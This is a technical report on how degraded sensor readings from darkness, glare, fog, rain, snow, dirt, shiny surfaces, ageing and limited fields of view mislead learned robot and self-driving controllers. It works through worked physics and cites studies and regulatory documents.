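# Degraded sensor data and unreliable decisions in learned robot controllers

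## Learned robot controllers and the sensor readings they depend on

A learned robot controller, also called a policy, is a program trained on data to turn sensor readings into a robot's actions. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, deriving the rules of motion from a model of the machine. The leading methods now learn the mapping from data, as the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes. Learned controllers steer cars, move the legs of walking robots and guide arms that fold laundry.

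Learned robot controllers depend on sensors, and ordinary conditions such as darkness, glare, fog, dirt and blocked views can produce degraded input, meaning readings that are noisy, offset, incomplete or out of date compared with what the sensor should report. A robot that acts on these readings can do the wrong thing while everything appears to be working. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, covers nine crashes of Tesla cars in which the driver-assistance software either did not detect that glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only just before impact.

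This report covers natural degradation, such as that caused by fog or mud. Deliberate attacks, such as a sticker designed to fool a camera, belong to a separate field. An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm, whereas weather and wear determine how often natural faults occur, so it makes sense to consider the frequency of these faults as well as their severity.

### One pass of the control loop

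When a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, the state of the world includes the positions of the cup and shelf and the angles of the arm's joints. The controller has no access to that state. It gets an observation, which is everything it receives from its sensors at one time step. For an arm, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists images from one or more cameras and proprioception, which is the robot's sensing of its own joint angles and gripper opening. The controller also receives a written instruction. A self-driving car may add lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, satellite positioning and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation.

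Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, write the loop in three steps, with s for the state, o for the observation, A for the actions and t for the time step:

- oₜ = O(sₜ): the sensors turn the state into an observation.
- Aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ): the controller π produces actions from the observation.
- sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, Aₜ): the world moves to a new state, which depends on those actions.

The sign ~ means "drawn from a probability distribution", since the same observation can lead to different actions and the same action to different outcomes. The loop then repeats from sₜ₊₁. The true state affects the controller's calculation only through O, so an error in O makes the arm move according to a scene that differs from the real one.

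Because each observation depends on the action before it, the loop can correct small mistakes. If the gripper drifts to the left of the cup, the next image shows the drift and the next action can remove it. But the correction is only as accurate as the images. If a knock has shifted the camera so that everything appears two centimetres to one side, the loop will steer the gripper to a point two centimetres from the cup. Mistakes can also compound, because a wrong action may bring the robot into a situation that its training data never contained, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Guo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that errors can grow with the square of the number of steps for a controller trained only on a fixed set of recordings, but only in proportion to the number of steps for one that practises in its environment and can recover from its own mistakes.

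Real controllers also have delays. OpenVLA, a large open model for robot arms, computes about six times a second on a desktop graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa, but motors often need tens of commands a second or more. Most recent arm controllers therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before switching to the next one, and meanwhile it is acting on an old observation. VLingNav, a navigation model that runs on a remote computer, needs up to 300 milliseconds for a step and about 100 more for the network. A robot moving at one metre a second would travel up to about 40 centimetres in that time.

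Most such models also use only the current observation. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a model trained on them can learn to rely on cues that are unrelated to the correct action. But without a history, the model has no earlier image to use when a hand passes in front of the camera.

### Modular systems and single networks

Engineers can connect observation to action in two broad ways. A modular system splits the work into stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes these stages in the classical self-driving design. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. An end-to-end controller instead uses one trained network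 to map sensor readings to driving commands.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the end-to-end idea back to ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one extra unit that tracked the brightness of the road. These fed 29 intermediate units and then 46 output units, which encoded how sharply to turn, without a list of objects at any stage.

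What counts as "end-to-end" is less clear today. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, which maps an image, vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly to an action, but also mentions networks that learn object detection or depth estimation as additional tasks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "overloaded" and uses it for systems whose parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour, regardless of their internal structure.

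The choice between a modular and an end-to-end design mainly changes where someone can look for a bad reading. In a modular system, an engineer can open the list of detected objects and find that a pedestrian is missing. Kapse considers this traceability the design's main strength and the spread of errors a weakness, since a traffic light misread in perception leads to a wrong path in planning and possibly a collision. Modular stages also discard information. A detector that passes on only a box and a label drops the rest of the scene, including any haze that made the label doubtful. An end-to-end network can in principle use that information, but when it makes a bad decision, it is hard to find out why. Neither design guarantees safety. Even in a modular system, a perception module that misses every pedestrian passes on the same empty list it would produce for an empty street.

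Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the most prominent recent kind of learned controller. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and add an action head, which produces movements (*FoveaVLA*, 2026). They then train the whole network on demonstrations, which people mostly record by operating the robot themselves. When the model runs, a visual encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The language model processes these together with the instruction and the robot's own state, and the action head converts the result into a chunk of actions. Kadam and Parsa date the term to the 2023 model RT-2 and find that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion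 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Some VLAs are a single network from image to action. Others use a slower model to choose a subtask or direction, which a separate low-level controller carries out. Many walking robots use this second design. The knowledge a VLA gains from web data helps it with unfamiliar objects and phrasings, but does not restore visual information missing from the camera images.

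### Four ways a reading can be wrong

Suppose a sensor should report the value x and reports z. Two kinds of error fit in one line:

z = x + b + ε

Here ε is random noise, which varies from reading to reading and averages towards zero, like the flickering last digit on a kitchen scale. The term b is systematic error, or bias, which shifts readings in one direction, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high for everybody. If the noise in each reading is independent, averaging n readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a hundred readings cut it tenfold, but b stays the same. Bias can also affect only some people or objects. A shop door with its sensor mounted too high opens for adults but not for small children, however many times they try.

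Missing data means that part or all of a reading is absent, as when a finger covers a phone's lens. For example, S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla recalls nearly 219,000 vehicles in US to fix glitch* describes cars in which the rear-view image could take up to 11 seconds to appear after a shift into reverse. The gap is obvious to a person, but a program may not detect it, because a network requires an image of fixed size and a covered lens still supplies one, full of dark pixels that are valid numbers.

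A stale sensor reading at time t is the true value from an earlier time, t − d. The resulting error is roughly the delay d multiplied by the speed at which things move, so a delay of a fifth of a second misplaces a car at a motorway speed of 30 metres a second by six metres. A stale image can still be sharp and well lit, and only a time stamp or a comparison with other sensors can reveal that it is old. Correcting one fault may also cause another. For example, averaging a robot's last ten camera frames, taken at ten a second, reduces noise but produces a picture that is on average almost half a second old.

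Tests do not cover the four kinds of degraded data evenly. Guo and colleagues tested VLAs against 17 disturbances, six of which affect the observation: random noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, image rotation and image shifts. These six include noise, missing data and systematic error, but none of the 17 delays an image.

### Distribution shift, operating conditions and reliability

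A learned controller works well only to the extent that its training data represent the conditions it meets in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the observations met in use and those the controller was trained on. It can come from the environment, as when a robot moves to a new kitchen, or from the sensor, as when grease gets on the lens. Kapse notes that training by imitation can hardly cover every driving situation. The size of a shift does not reliably predict its effect. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that even minor shifts, ones a person might not notice, can take a controller outside the conditions it has enough experience of to be reliable, and that it may then fail abruptly. Kadam and Parsa likewise review tests in which VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

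Degraded input and distribution shift overlap, but they are different problems. Fog is a distribution shift for a car trained only in sunshine. It is familiar to a car trained on thousands of foggy drives, but it hides pedestrians just as much. More training data can make fog familiar, but when no light from a pedestrian reaches the camera, the car needs a different sensor or a lower speed.

Engineers limit the problem by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather, light) in which a system is meant to function. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. Agia uses "operational envelope" for the range of tasks and environments in which a robot can be expected to perform competently. The two may differ, since a manufacturer declares a design domain but only testing can establish an envelope. Weather is also an awkward way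 to define a domain's limits, because what matters is its effect on the sensors. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility by conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain may fall outside this definition because the car has wipers, and darkness because it has headlights. To stay inside such a domain, a car has to detect when it is leaving, often with the sensors that are failing.

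Reliability means performing as required under stated conditions for a stated time, and a system with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. Suppose a detector in a self-driving car is right in 99.9 per cent of camera frames. At ten frames a second it processes 36,000 frames an hour and gets 36 of them wrong. If those errors are scattered, each one can be corrected from the next frame. If all 36 come in a row, as the car turns into a low sun, the accuracy is the same but the car drives for 3.6 seconds without detecting what is ahead. An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. A robot that completes 98 per cent of its tasks by day and 50 per cent by night will have a success rate of almost 96 per cent if one test in twenty takes place at night. Agia argues that reliability in deployment "differs fundamentally" from strong results in training or controlled tests,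 and cites the experience of self-driving cars as evidence that neither a particular type of model nor more data is enough to secure it.

### Why a learned controller always produces an action

A programmer who anticipates a laser scanner fault can write a controller that stops the robot when the scanner returns too few points. A learned controller has no such check unless somebody adds one. It is a mathematical function that returns an output for any input of the right size. In ALVINN, a black image still produces a pattern across the 46 output units, which determines the steering. RT-2 picks its movements from a fixed vocabulary of action symbols. Many newer VLAs start from random numbers and adjust them step by step until they form an action, and this procedure runs to the end even if a lens cap covers the camera.

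Ordinary training does nothing to change this. In imitation learning the developer has N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and the demonstrator's action aᵢ, and adjusts the network to make the average difference small. One common version of the quantity to be reduced is

(1/N) Σ |π(oᵢ) − aᵢ|

Every term compares one action with another. No term represents an unusable image, and the controller has no output for reporting one. Adding blurred or blacked-out images to the training data does not by itself fix this, because each image is still labelled with a movement, often chosen by a person who could see the scene clearly. Reinforcement learning, in which the controller practises and collects rewards, has the same limitation. Kapse gives progress towards the goal and collision avoidance as typical rewards. A car trained with these rewards in simulated fog might learn to slow down, which is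 useful, but it would still have no way to report the reason.

Some models compute a confidence score. Kadam and Parsa describe one, AsyncVLA, that revises low-confidence parts of an action before the robot carries it out. But the score applies to the action, so an action based on a sharp, well-lit but stale image may well score high.

Hand-written programs can miss sensor faults too. They catch the faults their programmers foresaw, but a wrong reading that looks plausible goes undetected. An engineer can also run the laser-scanner rule beside a learned controller as a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the controller's inputs or actions look unreliable. However, the limit is hard to set. An engineer can often work out how many laser points a hand-written controller needs, but nobody can read that number off a large trained network. Agia's point about opacity applies here,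 because a controller well within its experience and one at the edge of it can look alike from the outside.

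## How light, weather and shiny surfaces corrupt sensor readings

A robot's cameras, depth cameras and lidar measure light from the scene, and its radar measures radio waves. An ordinary camera relies on sunlight or lamps, whereas lidar, radar and many depth cameras emit their own signal and measure its reflection. A reading can go wrong because of the lighting, the air, the reflecting surface, the window in front of the sensor or the electronics behind it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of car sensors by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. The cause affects how long a fault lasts, so a dead pixel is permanent, for example, while fog lifts within hours.

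Outdoor sensors spend a small but regular share of their time in bad weather. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor site where Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed sensors at fixed targets day and night. Between January 2022 and March 2024, the site had 1,062 hours of rain, about 5 per cent of the time, and 206 hours of fog or mist with visibility below 1,000 metres, about 1 per cent.

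### Cameras in darkness and bright light

A camera lens focuses light onto a chip made up of pixels. Light that lands on a pixel frees electrons, and at the end of the exposure the chip measures how many have collected. A grid of colour filters lets each pixel record only red, green or blue. A processor inside the camera then fills in the missing colours and adjusts the brightness.

Light arrives in random fluctuations, so a pixel that collects S electrons on average will typically be off by about √S in any one exposure. The electronics that read the pixel add an error of their own, called read noise, of r electrons. The two errors are independent, which means that their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

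SNR = S / √(S + r²)

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a well-lit pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so the noise is about 1 per cent of the signal. The ratio falls to 9.6 at 100 electrons and to 2.3 at 10 electrons, where the noise is more than 40 per cent of the signal. Brightening the image afterwards does not improve the ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. A brightened night image can therefore have the same average brightness as a daytime one but contain far less information.

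Too much light saturates a camera's pixels. Each pixel can hold only so many electrons, and once it is full, a white van and the sun's reflection in its windscreen give the same reading. That reading looks valid, but no later processing can recover the lost detail. A shorter exposure can keep the sky from saturating, but the shadows then get even fewer electrons. Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to cover a wider range of brightness, although a moving object may shift between the two.

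Glare can hide an object without saturating the image. Strong light that scatters inside the lens or off a dusty window adds a pale haze to the picture. Suppose a pedestrian's coat produces 100 more electrons per pixel than the road behind it. If the glare adds 10,000 electrons to each pixel, it also adds about 100 electrons of noise, so the difference between coat and road is no larger than the noise.

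Movement during the exposure smears the image. For an object moving sideways, the length of the smear in pixels is

blur = f · v · t / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels (the focal length divided by the width of a pixel), v is the sideways speed, t is the exposure time and Z is the distance. One of the cameras that Smith and colleagues used has a 25-millimetre lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, so f is about 8,300 pixels. A pedestrian who crosses at 1.5 metres a second, 50 metres away, would smear over 2.5 pixels in an exposure of 10 milliseconds and over 10 pixels in one of 40 milliseconds. Robot arms have wider lenses but work much closer to things. With f = 600 pixels, a wrist camera that moves at half a metre a second past a cup 30 centimetres away smears it over 20 pixels in 20 milliseconds.

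In the dark, a longer exposure makes a camera image less noisy but more blurred. Making the exposure ten times longer raises the count from 10 electrons to 100 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.3 to 9.6, and makes the blur ten times longer. A wider lens opening or a lamp brings in more light without lengthening the exposure.

### Fog and rain in camera images

Fog removes light from the scene and adds light of its own. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, compute each foggy pixel with a standard model from atmospheric optics:

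I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how dense the fog is. The first term shrinks with distance while the second grows, so distant objects fade into an even grey. Contrast falls as e^(−βd). With β = 0.04 per metre, about 13.5 per cent of the contrast is left at 50 metres and under 2 per cent at 100 metres.

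Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, or meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 per cent of its original strength. *A simple experimental method to estimate and benchmark automotive LIDARs performance* (Cassanelli, Cattini and colleagues, 2024) derives visibility as ln(20)/β, or about 3/β, where β is the extinction coefficient. Fog with β = 0.04 has a visibility of about 75 metres, and the densest fog in *FogDrive*, with β = 0.06, has a visibility of 50 metres.

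Software can stretch the contrast of a foggy picture, but it stretches the noise too. Darkness and fog together do more harm than a test of either one alone would suggest. A coat that is 20 per cent darker than its background in clear air is only 2.7 per cent darker at 50 metres in the example fog. In daylight, with noise at 1 per cent, a single pixel can still show that difference. At dusk, with 100 electrons per pixel and noise at about 10 per cent, it cannot, though averaging over the many pixels that cover the coat recovers some of the loss.

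Smith and colleagues measured how sharply their camera rendered the edge of a black-and-white target. During heavy rain in October 2022, sharpness rose with visibility up to about 1,000 metres and then levelled off. However, the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when it was too dark to see the target clearly, so we can learn little about the effect of rain itself from the most extreme conditions. In August 2022, fog cut visibility to 49 metres. Sharpness improved slightly as the fog began to lift, then became erratic because the camera was overexposing the white part of the target.

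Researchers can control the weather more closely in an indoor hall. Fadl, Schön and colleagues, in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled a test hall with fog until visibility was about 8 metres, then recorded images as it cleared to 100 metres. They also sprayed rain at five rates from 20 to 100 millimetres an hour. They then tested whether two widely used object detectors, YOLO11 and DETR, could find a pedestrian dummy in the images. In dry air at 50 metres, YOLO11 detected it with a confidence of 0.72 and DETR with 0.97. In the heaviest rain, at 40 metres, YOLO11 detected nothing, while DETR still reported a confidence of 0.87. Both networks were given the same images, so in this case the rain had left enough information for DETR to detect the dummy but not for YOLO11. The comparison covers a single dummy, and a confidence score is a network's own estimate,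 so the figures are better evidence of where detection stops than of how accurate it is.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. The distance to an object is half the pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 100 metres away returns in about two-thirds of a microsecond. The sensor aims the beam in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of points that each have a position and a brightness. Some newer lidars compare frequencies instead of timing pulses. Both kinds supply their own light, so they work at night.

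A lidar's light has to cross the fog twice, so the strength of the echo is proportional to e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. In fog with a coefficient of 0.04 per metre, an object at 50 metres returns e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent, of the light it would return in clear air. A camera keeps 13.5 per cent of the contrast. If the coefficient is the same for both sensors, the fraction of the echo that remains is the square of the fraction of contrast that remains. The two percentages measure different things, since a camera needs contrast and a lidar needs an echo strong enough for its detector to register.

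Fog droplets also reflect some of the laser light straight back. When this reflection is stronger than the weakened echo from an object, the lidar can report a point in the fog instead, and Panwar and colleagues include this effect in their simulation. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026), which covers drives through heavy artificial fog on a closed track, shows a dense cluster of such false points within 3 metres of two roof-mounted lidars. The controller then receives an obstacle where there is only air, and no points from the car further on. The missing points are harder to deal with, because open road can also produce no echo. Smith and colleagues warn that a vehicle whose range has fallen from 100 metres to 20 must not conclude that the space beyond 20 metres is empty.

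How far a lidar can detect things in such fog depends partly on how range is defined. Lee estimates an extinction coefficient of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre from the way the brightness of near points falls with distance, and converts this to a range of about 17 to 19 metres. One of the lidars at the British site has a range of 220 metres in clear air. Lee's conversion divides 3.912 by the coefficient and gives 3.912 as the constant for a 5 per cent threshold, but 3.912 is ln(50), the constant for a 2 per cent threshold. The constant for 5 per cent is ln(20), or 3.0, which gives a range of about 14 metres. Neither range comes directly from the lidar's echo, which at 18 metres would be about 0.04 per cent of its clear-air strength. Lee's comparison with measured detection distances in six fog runs is more persuasive. A simple regression on the fog measurements predicted, with an average error of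 2 metres, the distance at which the lidar first registered an object.

Fog can hide parts of an object from a lidar without blocking the echo completely. *Fog-FWL* (2026) compared the peak echo of each lidar ray with and without a patch of machine-made fog between the sensor and parked target vehicles. Parts of the vehicles tended to vanish from the data when the echo fell below 40 per cent of its clear-air strength. This threshold should vary with distance and surface, because a pale car nearby starts with a much stronger echo than a dark one far away.

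The total amount of fog along the beam determines how much a lidar's echo weakens, so a lidar can still work at very low visibility if the fog covers only a short distance. Zhan and Northrop (2021), in *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, found that a lidar in an enclosed chamber could still measure its target, with a weakened echo, when visibility was below 6 metres. Cassanelli and colleagues use the same principle to make testing cheaper. They put a transparent box, 1 metre on each side, between the lidar and a distant target and fill only the box with fog. A metre of dense fog can absorb as much light as a long stretch of thin fog. But droplets also scatter light, and the position of the fog determines where the false echoes appear, so the box should reproduce the weakening better than the false echoes.

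### Rain, snow and difficult surfaces for lidar

Raindrops are larger and much further apart than fog droplets. They produce scattered, short-lived false points and weaken the echoes from real objects. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks false points as the most severe effect of bad weather on lidar, ahead of shorter range and weaker echoes. A passing lorry can raise a cloud of spray after the rain has stopped, and a roadside rain gauge will not record it.

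Field measurements differ on whether rain reduces the number of points a lidar records. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites tests on real roads in which returns became substantially fewer and weaker as rain increased and visibility dropped. Smith and colleagues also found weaker echoes in a downpour, but the number of points on their target rose. In the lighter rain that followed, they found no strong link between rain rate and echo strength. Fog also produced weaker echoes and more points, with the target growing steadily brighter and the number of points falling as visibility improved to about 750 metres. They suggest that water on the target's surface scattered light and added faint points. More points therefore do not always mean better data. Their targets were highly reflective panels at fixed distances, which may explain why their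 results differ from those on real roads.

Snow combines several of these problems. *WeatherMamba* cites controlled snowfall experiments in which the laser light weakened, flakes sent back false echoes and snow built up on the sensor. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* reports field tests of lidars at two common wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nanometres, and links snowfall to echoes that were weaker on average and varied less in strength. Weaker echoes make dark objects easier to miss, and the smaller variation makes it harder to tell different kinds of object apart. Water absorbs less light at 905 nanometres than at 1,550, which favours the shorter wavelength, but a lidar's range also depends on its laser's power and its detector's sensitivity.

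Artificial weather has to be checked as carefully as the sensors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports measurements from an outdoor rain field in Germany where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour delivered averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. The length of the wet stretch matters too. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes tests on the same track in which the rain covered at most 112 metres at the lightest setting, 56 at the middle one and 28 at the heaviest. Multiplying each rate setting by its length gives 1,120, 1,400 and 1,400, so a beam that crossed the whole field met about as much water at the heaviest setting as at the middle one. A lidar might seem to cope well with the heaviest rain only because the beam passed through such a short stretch of it.

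Some surfaces corrupt lidar readings even in perfect weather. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensor designs for self-driving cars, notes that dark objects may return few points and that glass, water and retroreflectors, such as those on road signs, can cause missing or unusual points. A beam may pass through a window and reflect off the room behind it, or bounce off wet asphalt and never return. Points also get sparser with distance, so a small, dark object far away may return only a handful. Possenti and colleagues note that pulses from another car's lidar can also add false points.

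### Depth cameras

Indoor robots often use a depth camera, which gives a distance for each pixel. One common type works like a pair of eyes. Two lenses a known distance B apart view the scene, and software finds the same point in both images. The nearer the point, the further it shifts between the two. With f the focal length in pixels and s the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = f · B / s

Blank walls have nothing to match, so a projector adds a pattern of infrared dots. The error grows quickly with distance because a far object produces only a small shift. If the software misjudges the shift by a small amount δ, the resulting error in distance is about

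ΔZ ≈ Z² · δ / (f · B)

Doubling the distance therefore makes the error four times as large. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, fitted a curve to a camera of this type, the Intel RealSense D435. With distance z and error σ in metres, it is

σ(z) = 0.001063 + 0.0007278z + 0.003949z²

This gives an error of about 6 millimetres at 1 metre, 18 at 2 metres and 67 at 4 metres. A gripper might tolerate an error of 6 millimetres. A robot can tolerate 67 millimetres when choosing a route across a room, but that is far too much for locating the handle of a cup.

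Shiny surfaces cause much larger errors, which this curve does not cover. A polished floor reflects the projected dots in the wrong direction, glass lets them through, and sunlight can overwhelm them. The software leaves a hole in the depth image where it finds no match, and it can produce a spike, a wildly wrong distance, where it matches the wrong dots. A navigation program that adds a spike to its map may place an obstacle on empty floor, making the robot stop or take a detour. More dangerously, the program may treat a hole as free space and steer the robot into a glass door.

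Averaging readings over time does little to correct this kind of error. Light from a window can fall on the same patch of floor in frame after frame, so repeated readings may reinforce a false obstacle. Tsai tested a wheeled robot on 10-metre routes through corridors with polished floors, past glass walls and over glossy tiles. In severe glare, the robot collided in 14 of 98 runs when it used ordinary depth mapping, and in 1 of 105 when a learned map of depth reliability filtered the readings first.

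### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves, usually at about 77 gigahertz in cars. Most car radars sweep the frequency up or down and calculate distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo. Movement towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, by about 5 kilohertz for a car approaching at 10 metres a second. Radar can therefore measure speed directly in a single reading, while a camera has to estimate it from how an object changes between images.

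Radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, according to Panwar and colleagues, so each one is at least a hundred times smaller than the wave and barely disturbs it. Car lidar has a wavelength of around 1 micrometre, close to the size of the smallest droplets, which scatter its light strongly. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, large enough to affect radar too.

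Smith and colleagues measured the effect of rain on a radar target 175 metres away. The echo weakened by 0.157 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain an hour. By that rule, rain at 10 millimetres an hour removes about 30 per cent of the echo's power, and rain at 50 millimetres an hour removes about 84 per cent. In a burst of more than 100 millimetres an hour, which included some hail, the echo dropped by 20 decibels, to one hundredth of its power, and the target almost disappeared. Such rain is rare in Britain. Some readings at the highest rates were far from what the rule predicts, so it is least dependable in the heaviest rain.

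Fog in the air has little effect on radar, but water that collects on the sensor can weaken its signal. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which fog and rain had negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. Its simulated dataset therefore leaves the radar data unchanged, as does *FogDrive*. But during a real fog in March 2022, Smith and colleagues recorded radar echoes that kept weakening through the night while visibility stayed about the same. They attribute this to water collecting on the sensor and the targets, and the echo from one of the three targets had still not recovered after the fog cleared. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved object detection at every fog density, but a simulation that leaves out water on the radar cover probably overstates the benefit.

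Radar's main weakness is its lack of detail. An antenna of width D cannot separate directions less than about λ/D radians apart, where λ is the wavelength. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. One pixel of the telephoto camera at the British site covers 6 millimetres at the same distance. Each radar target there appeared as one or a few points. Radar can detect that something is 50 metres ahead and closing at a certain speed, but may not distinguish one person from two standing side by side.

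Radar also picks up false objects. Radio waves bounce off metal barriers, walls and other vehicles, and these indirect echoes arrive late and from the wrong direction. The radar may then report a ghost target, a vehicle where there is none. A ghost can persist from one reading to the next and move as a real vehicle would, so a program that waits for a second sighting will not reject it. Possenti and colleagues also list interference from other radars and clutter from the surroundings.

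### Water, dirt and ageing

Water on a sensor's window can degrade its readings more than the rain beyond it. A drop on a camera's window is too close to be in focus, so it blurs a whole patch of the image. During a second spell of rain on the day of the October 2022 downpour, the rate never exceeded 7 millimetres an hour, and the camera's images stayed sharp for about half an hour. Then drops began to form on the window of its housing, and sharpness at times fell below the level Smith and colleagues had recorded in the much heavier rain earlier that day.

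Water also stays on sensors after the rain stops. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the downpour, and the delay differed between them. Measurements from a separate test instrument, which sent radio waves 150 metres from one weatherproof box to another, support the explanation that wet surfaces were the cause. Smith and colleagues calculated how much the raindrops in the air should have weakened each signal. Their prediction was fairly close for the radar but much too low for the instrument, whose waves passed through two wet surfaces. The instrument's signal also took longer to recover than the radar's.

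Rain rate and visibility are poor guides to how well a particular sensor is working. Even with five instruments measuring raindrops across a site 250 metres long, the estimate of rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres an hour in the heaviest rain. Smith and colleagues conclude that a vehicle will also need a way to judge how well its own sensors are working.

Mud, ice and dust block light much as water does, but they do not dry off. A patch of mud on a lidar blocks the same directions in every scan, leaving a blind zone that turns with the vehicle. Deposits on a radar cover weaken the signal. Faults can also combine. A thin layer of dust on a camera window may be harmless in the shade but turn white as soon as the car faces a low sun. Heaters, water-repellent coatings and wipers help, although years of wiping can wear the surface.

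Ageing degrades sensors more slowly. Possenti and colleagues describe lidar lasers that lose power, light detectors that become less sensitive and rotating parts that wear until the sensor scans more slowly or covers a narrower field. Camera pixels fail, sometimes because another vehicle's lidar has burned them, and radar amplifiers weaken. The effect on range can be modest at first. For a surface wider than the laser beam, the strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance, so a lidar that has lost 20 per cent of its power loses about 11 per cent of its range in clear air. Such a decline is easy to overlook because it is gradual. Heat and vibration can also shift a sensor slightly in its mount, which adds a systematic error to every position it reports.

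No sensor copes well with every condition, and some conditions, fog above all, degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Depth camera with infrared projector | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | More noise, or more blur from longer exposures | Little effect | Little effect on depth; colour image gets noisy | No effect |
| Low sun and glare | Saturated areas; faint objects lost in a pale veil | Direct sun can add noise | Sunlight overwhelms the dots and leaves holes | Little effect |
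| Fog (extinction 0.04 per metre, object at 50 metres) | 13.5% of contrast left | 1.8% of echo left; false points nearby | Used mainly indoors | Little loss in the air; water on the cover weakens the echo |
| Heavy rain | Lower contrast; drops on the window smear the image | Weaker echoes and scattered false points | Used mainly indoors | About 16% of echo power left at 50 mm an hour and 175 metres |
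| Snow | Flakes hide parts of the scene | Weaker echoes, false points and build-up on the window | Used mainly indoors | Build-up on the cover weakens the echo |
| Glass and shiny surfaces | Reflections resemble real objects | Missing or misplaced points | Holes and spikes | Ghost targets from metal and walls |
| Dirt on the window | Blurred or hidden patches | Missing directions | Holes | Weaker echo |
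| Ageing | Dead pixels | Shorter range, more noise, slower scanning | Shifted lenses bias every distance | Weaker amplification |

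## What limited fields of view and rough terrain hide from a robot

A sensor can work perfectly and still miss information the robot needs. A sharp, well-lit, up-to-date image doesn't show the floor behind the robot or the step below a ledge. The problem is worst for walking robots, because their feet land on ground that has already left the camera's view.

### Fields of view and blind zones

At a distance d, a camera with an angle of view θ covers a strip of width

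w = 2d · tan(θ/2)

A camera with a 70-degree field of view sees an area about 4.2 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres, 0.7 metres wide at half a metre and 14 centimetres wide at 10 centimetres. A camera on a robot's wrist therefore loses sight of most of the table as the gripper closes in on a cup. A camera beside the table keeps the whole scene in view, but the arm can block part of it. A forearm 10 centimetres wide, half a metre from the camera, hides a strip 20 centimetres wide on a surface 1 metre from the camera, which is enough to hide the cup.

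A camera's vertical field of view determines how much ground a walking robot misses in front of its feet. If the camera is at height h and its lowest ray points φ degrees below the horizontal, the nearest visible ground is h / tan φ away. For a level camera half a metre up with a vertical field of view of 60 degrees, φ is 30 degrees and the blind zone extends 87 centimetres forward. Tilting the camera down by 45 degrees shrinks the blind zone to 13 centimetres, but the view ends 1.9 metres ahead. *QuadPiPS* (2025), which describes a footstep planner for four-legged robots, used a 45-degree tilt because a camera pointing straight ahead missed much of the ground the robot needed to see when stepping off a platform.

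Downward steps are especially hard to see because the edge blocks the view of the level below. If a camera is at height h above the upper level and distance x from the edge, a drop of H hides a strip of the lower level about x · H / h long. On stairs with steps 17 centimetres high and 29 centimetres deep, a camera 0.5 metres up and 1 metre from the edge has 34 centimetres hidden from it, more than the whole first tread. Moving closer shortens the hidden strip, but by the time it is shorter than the tread, the tread is below the camera's field of view, so the level camera in this example never captures any of the first tread.

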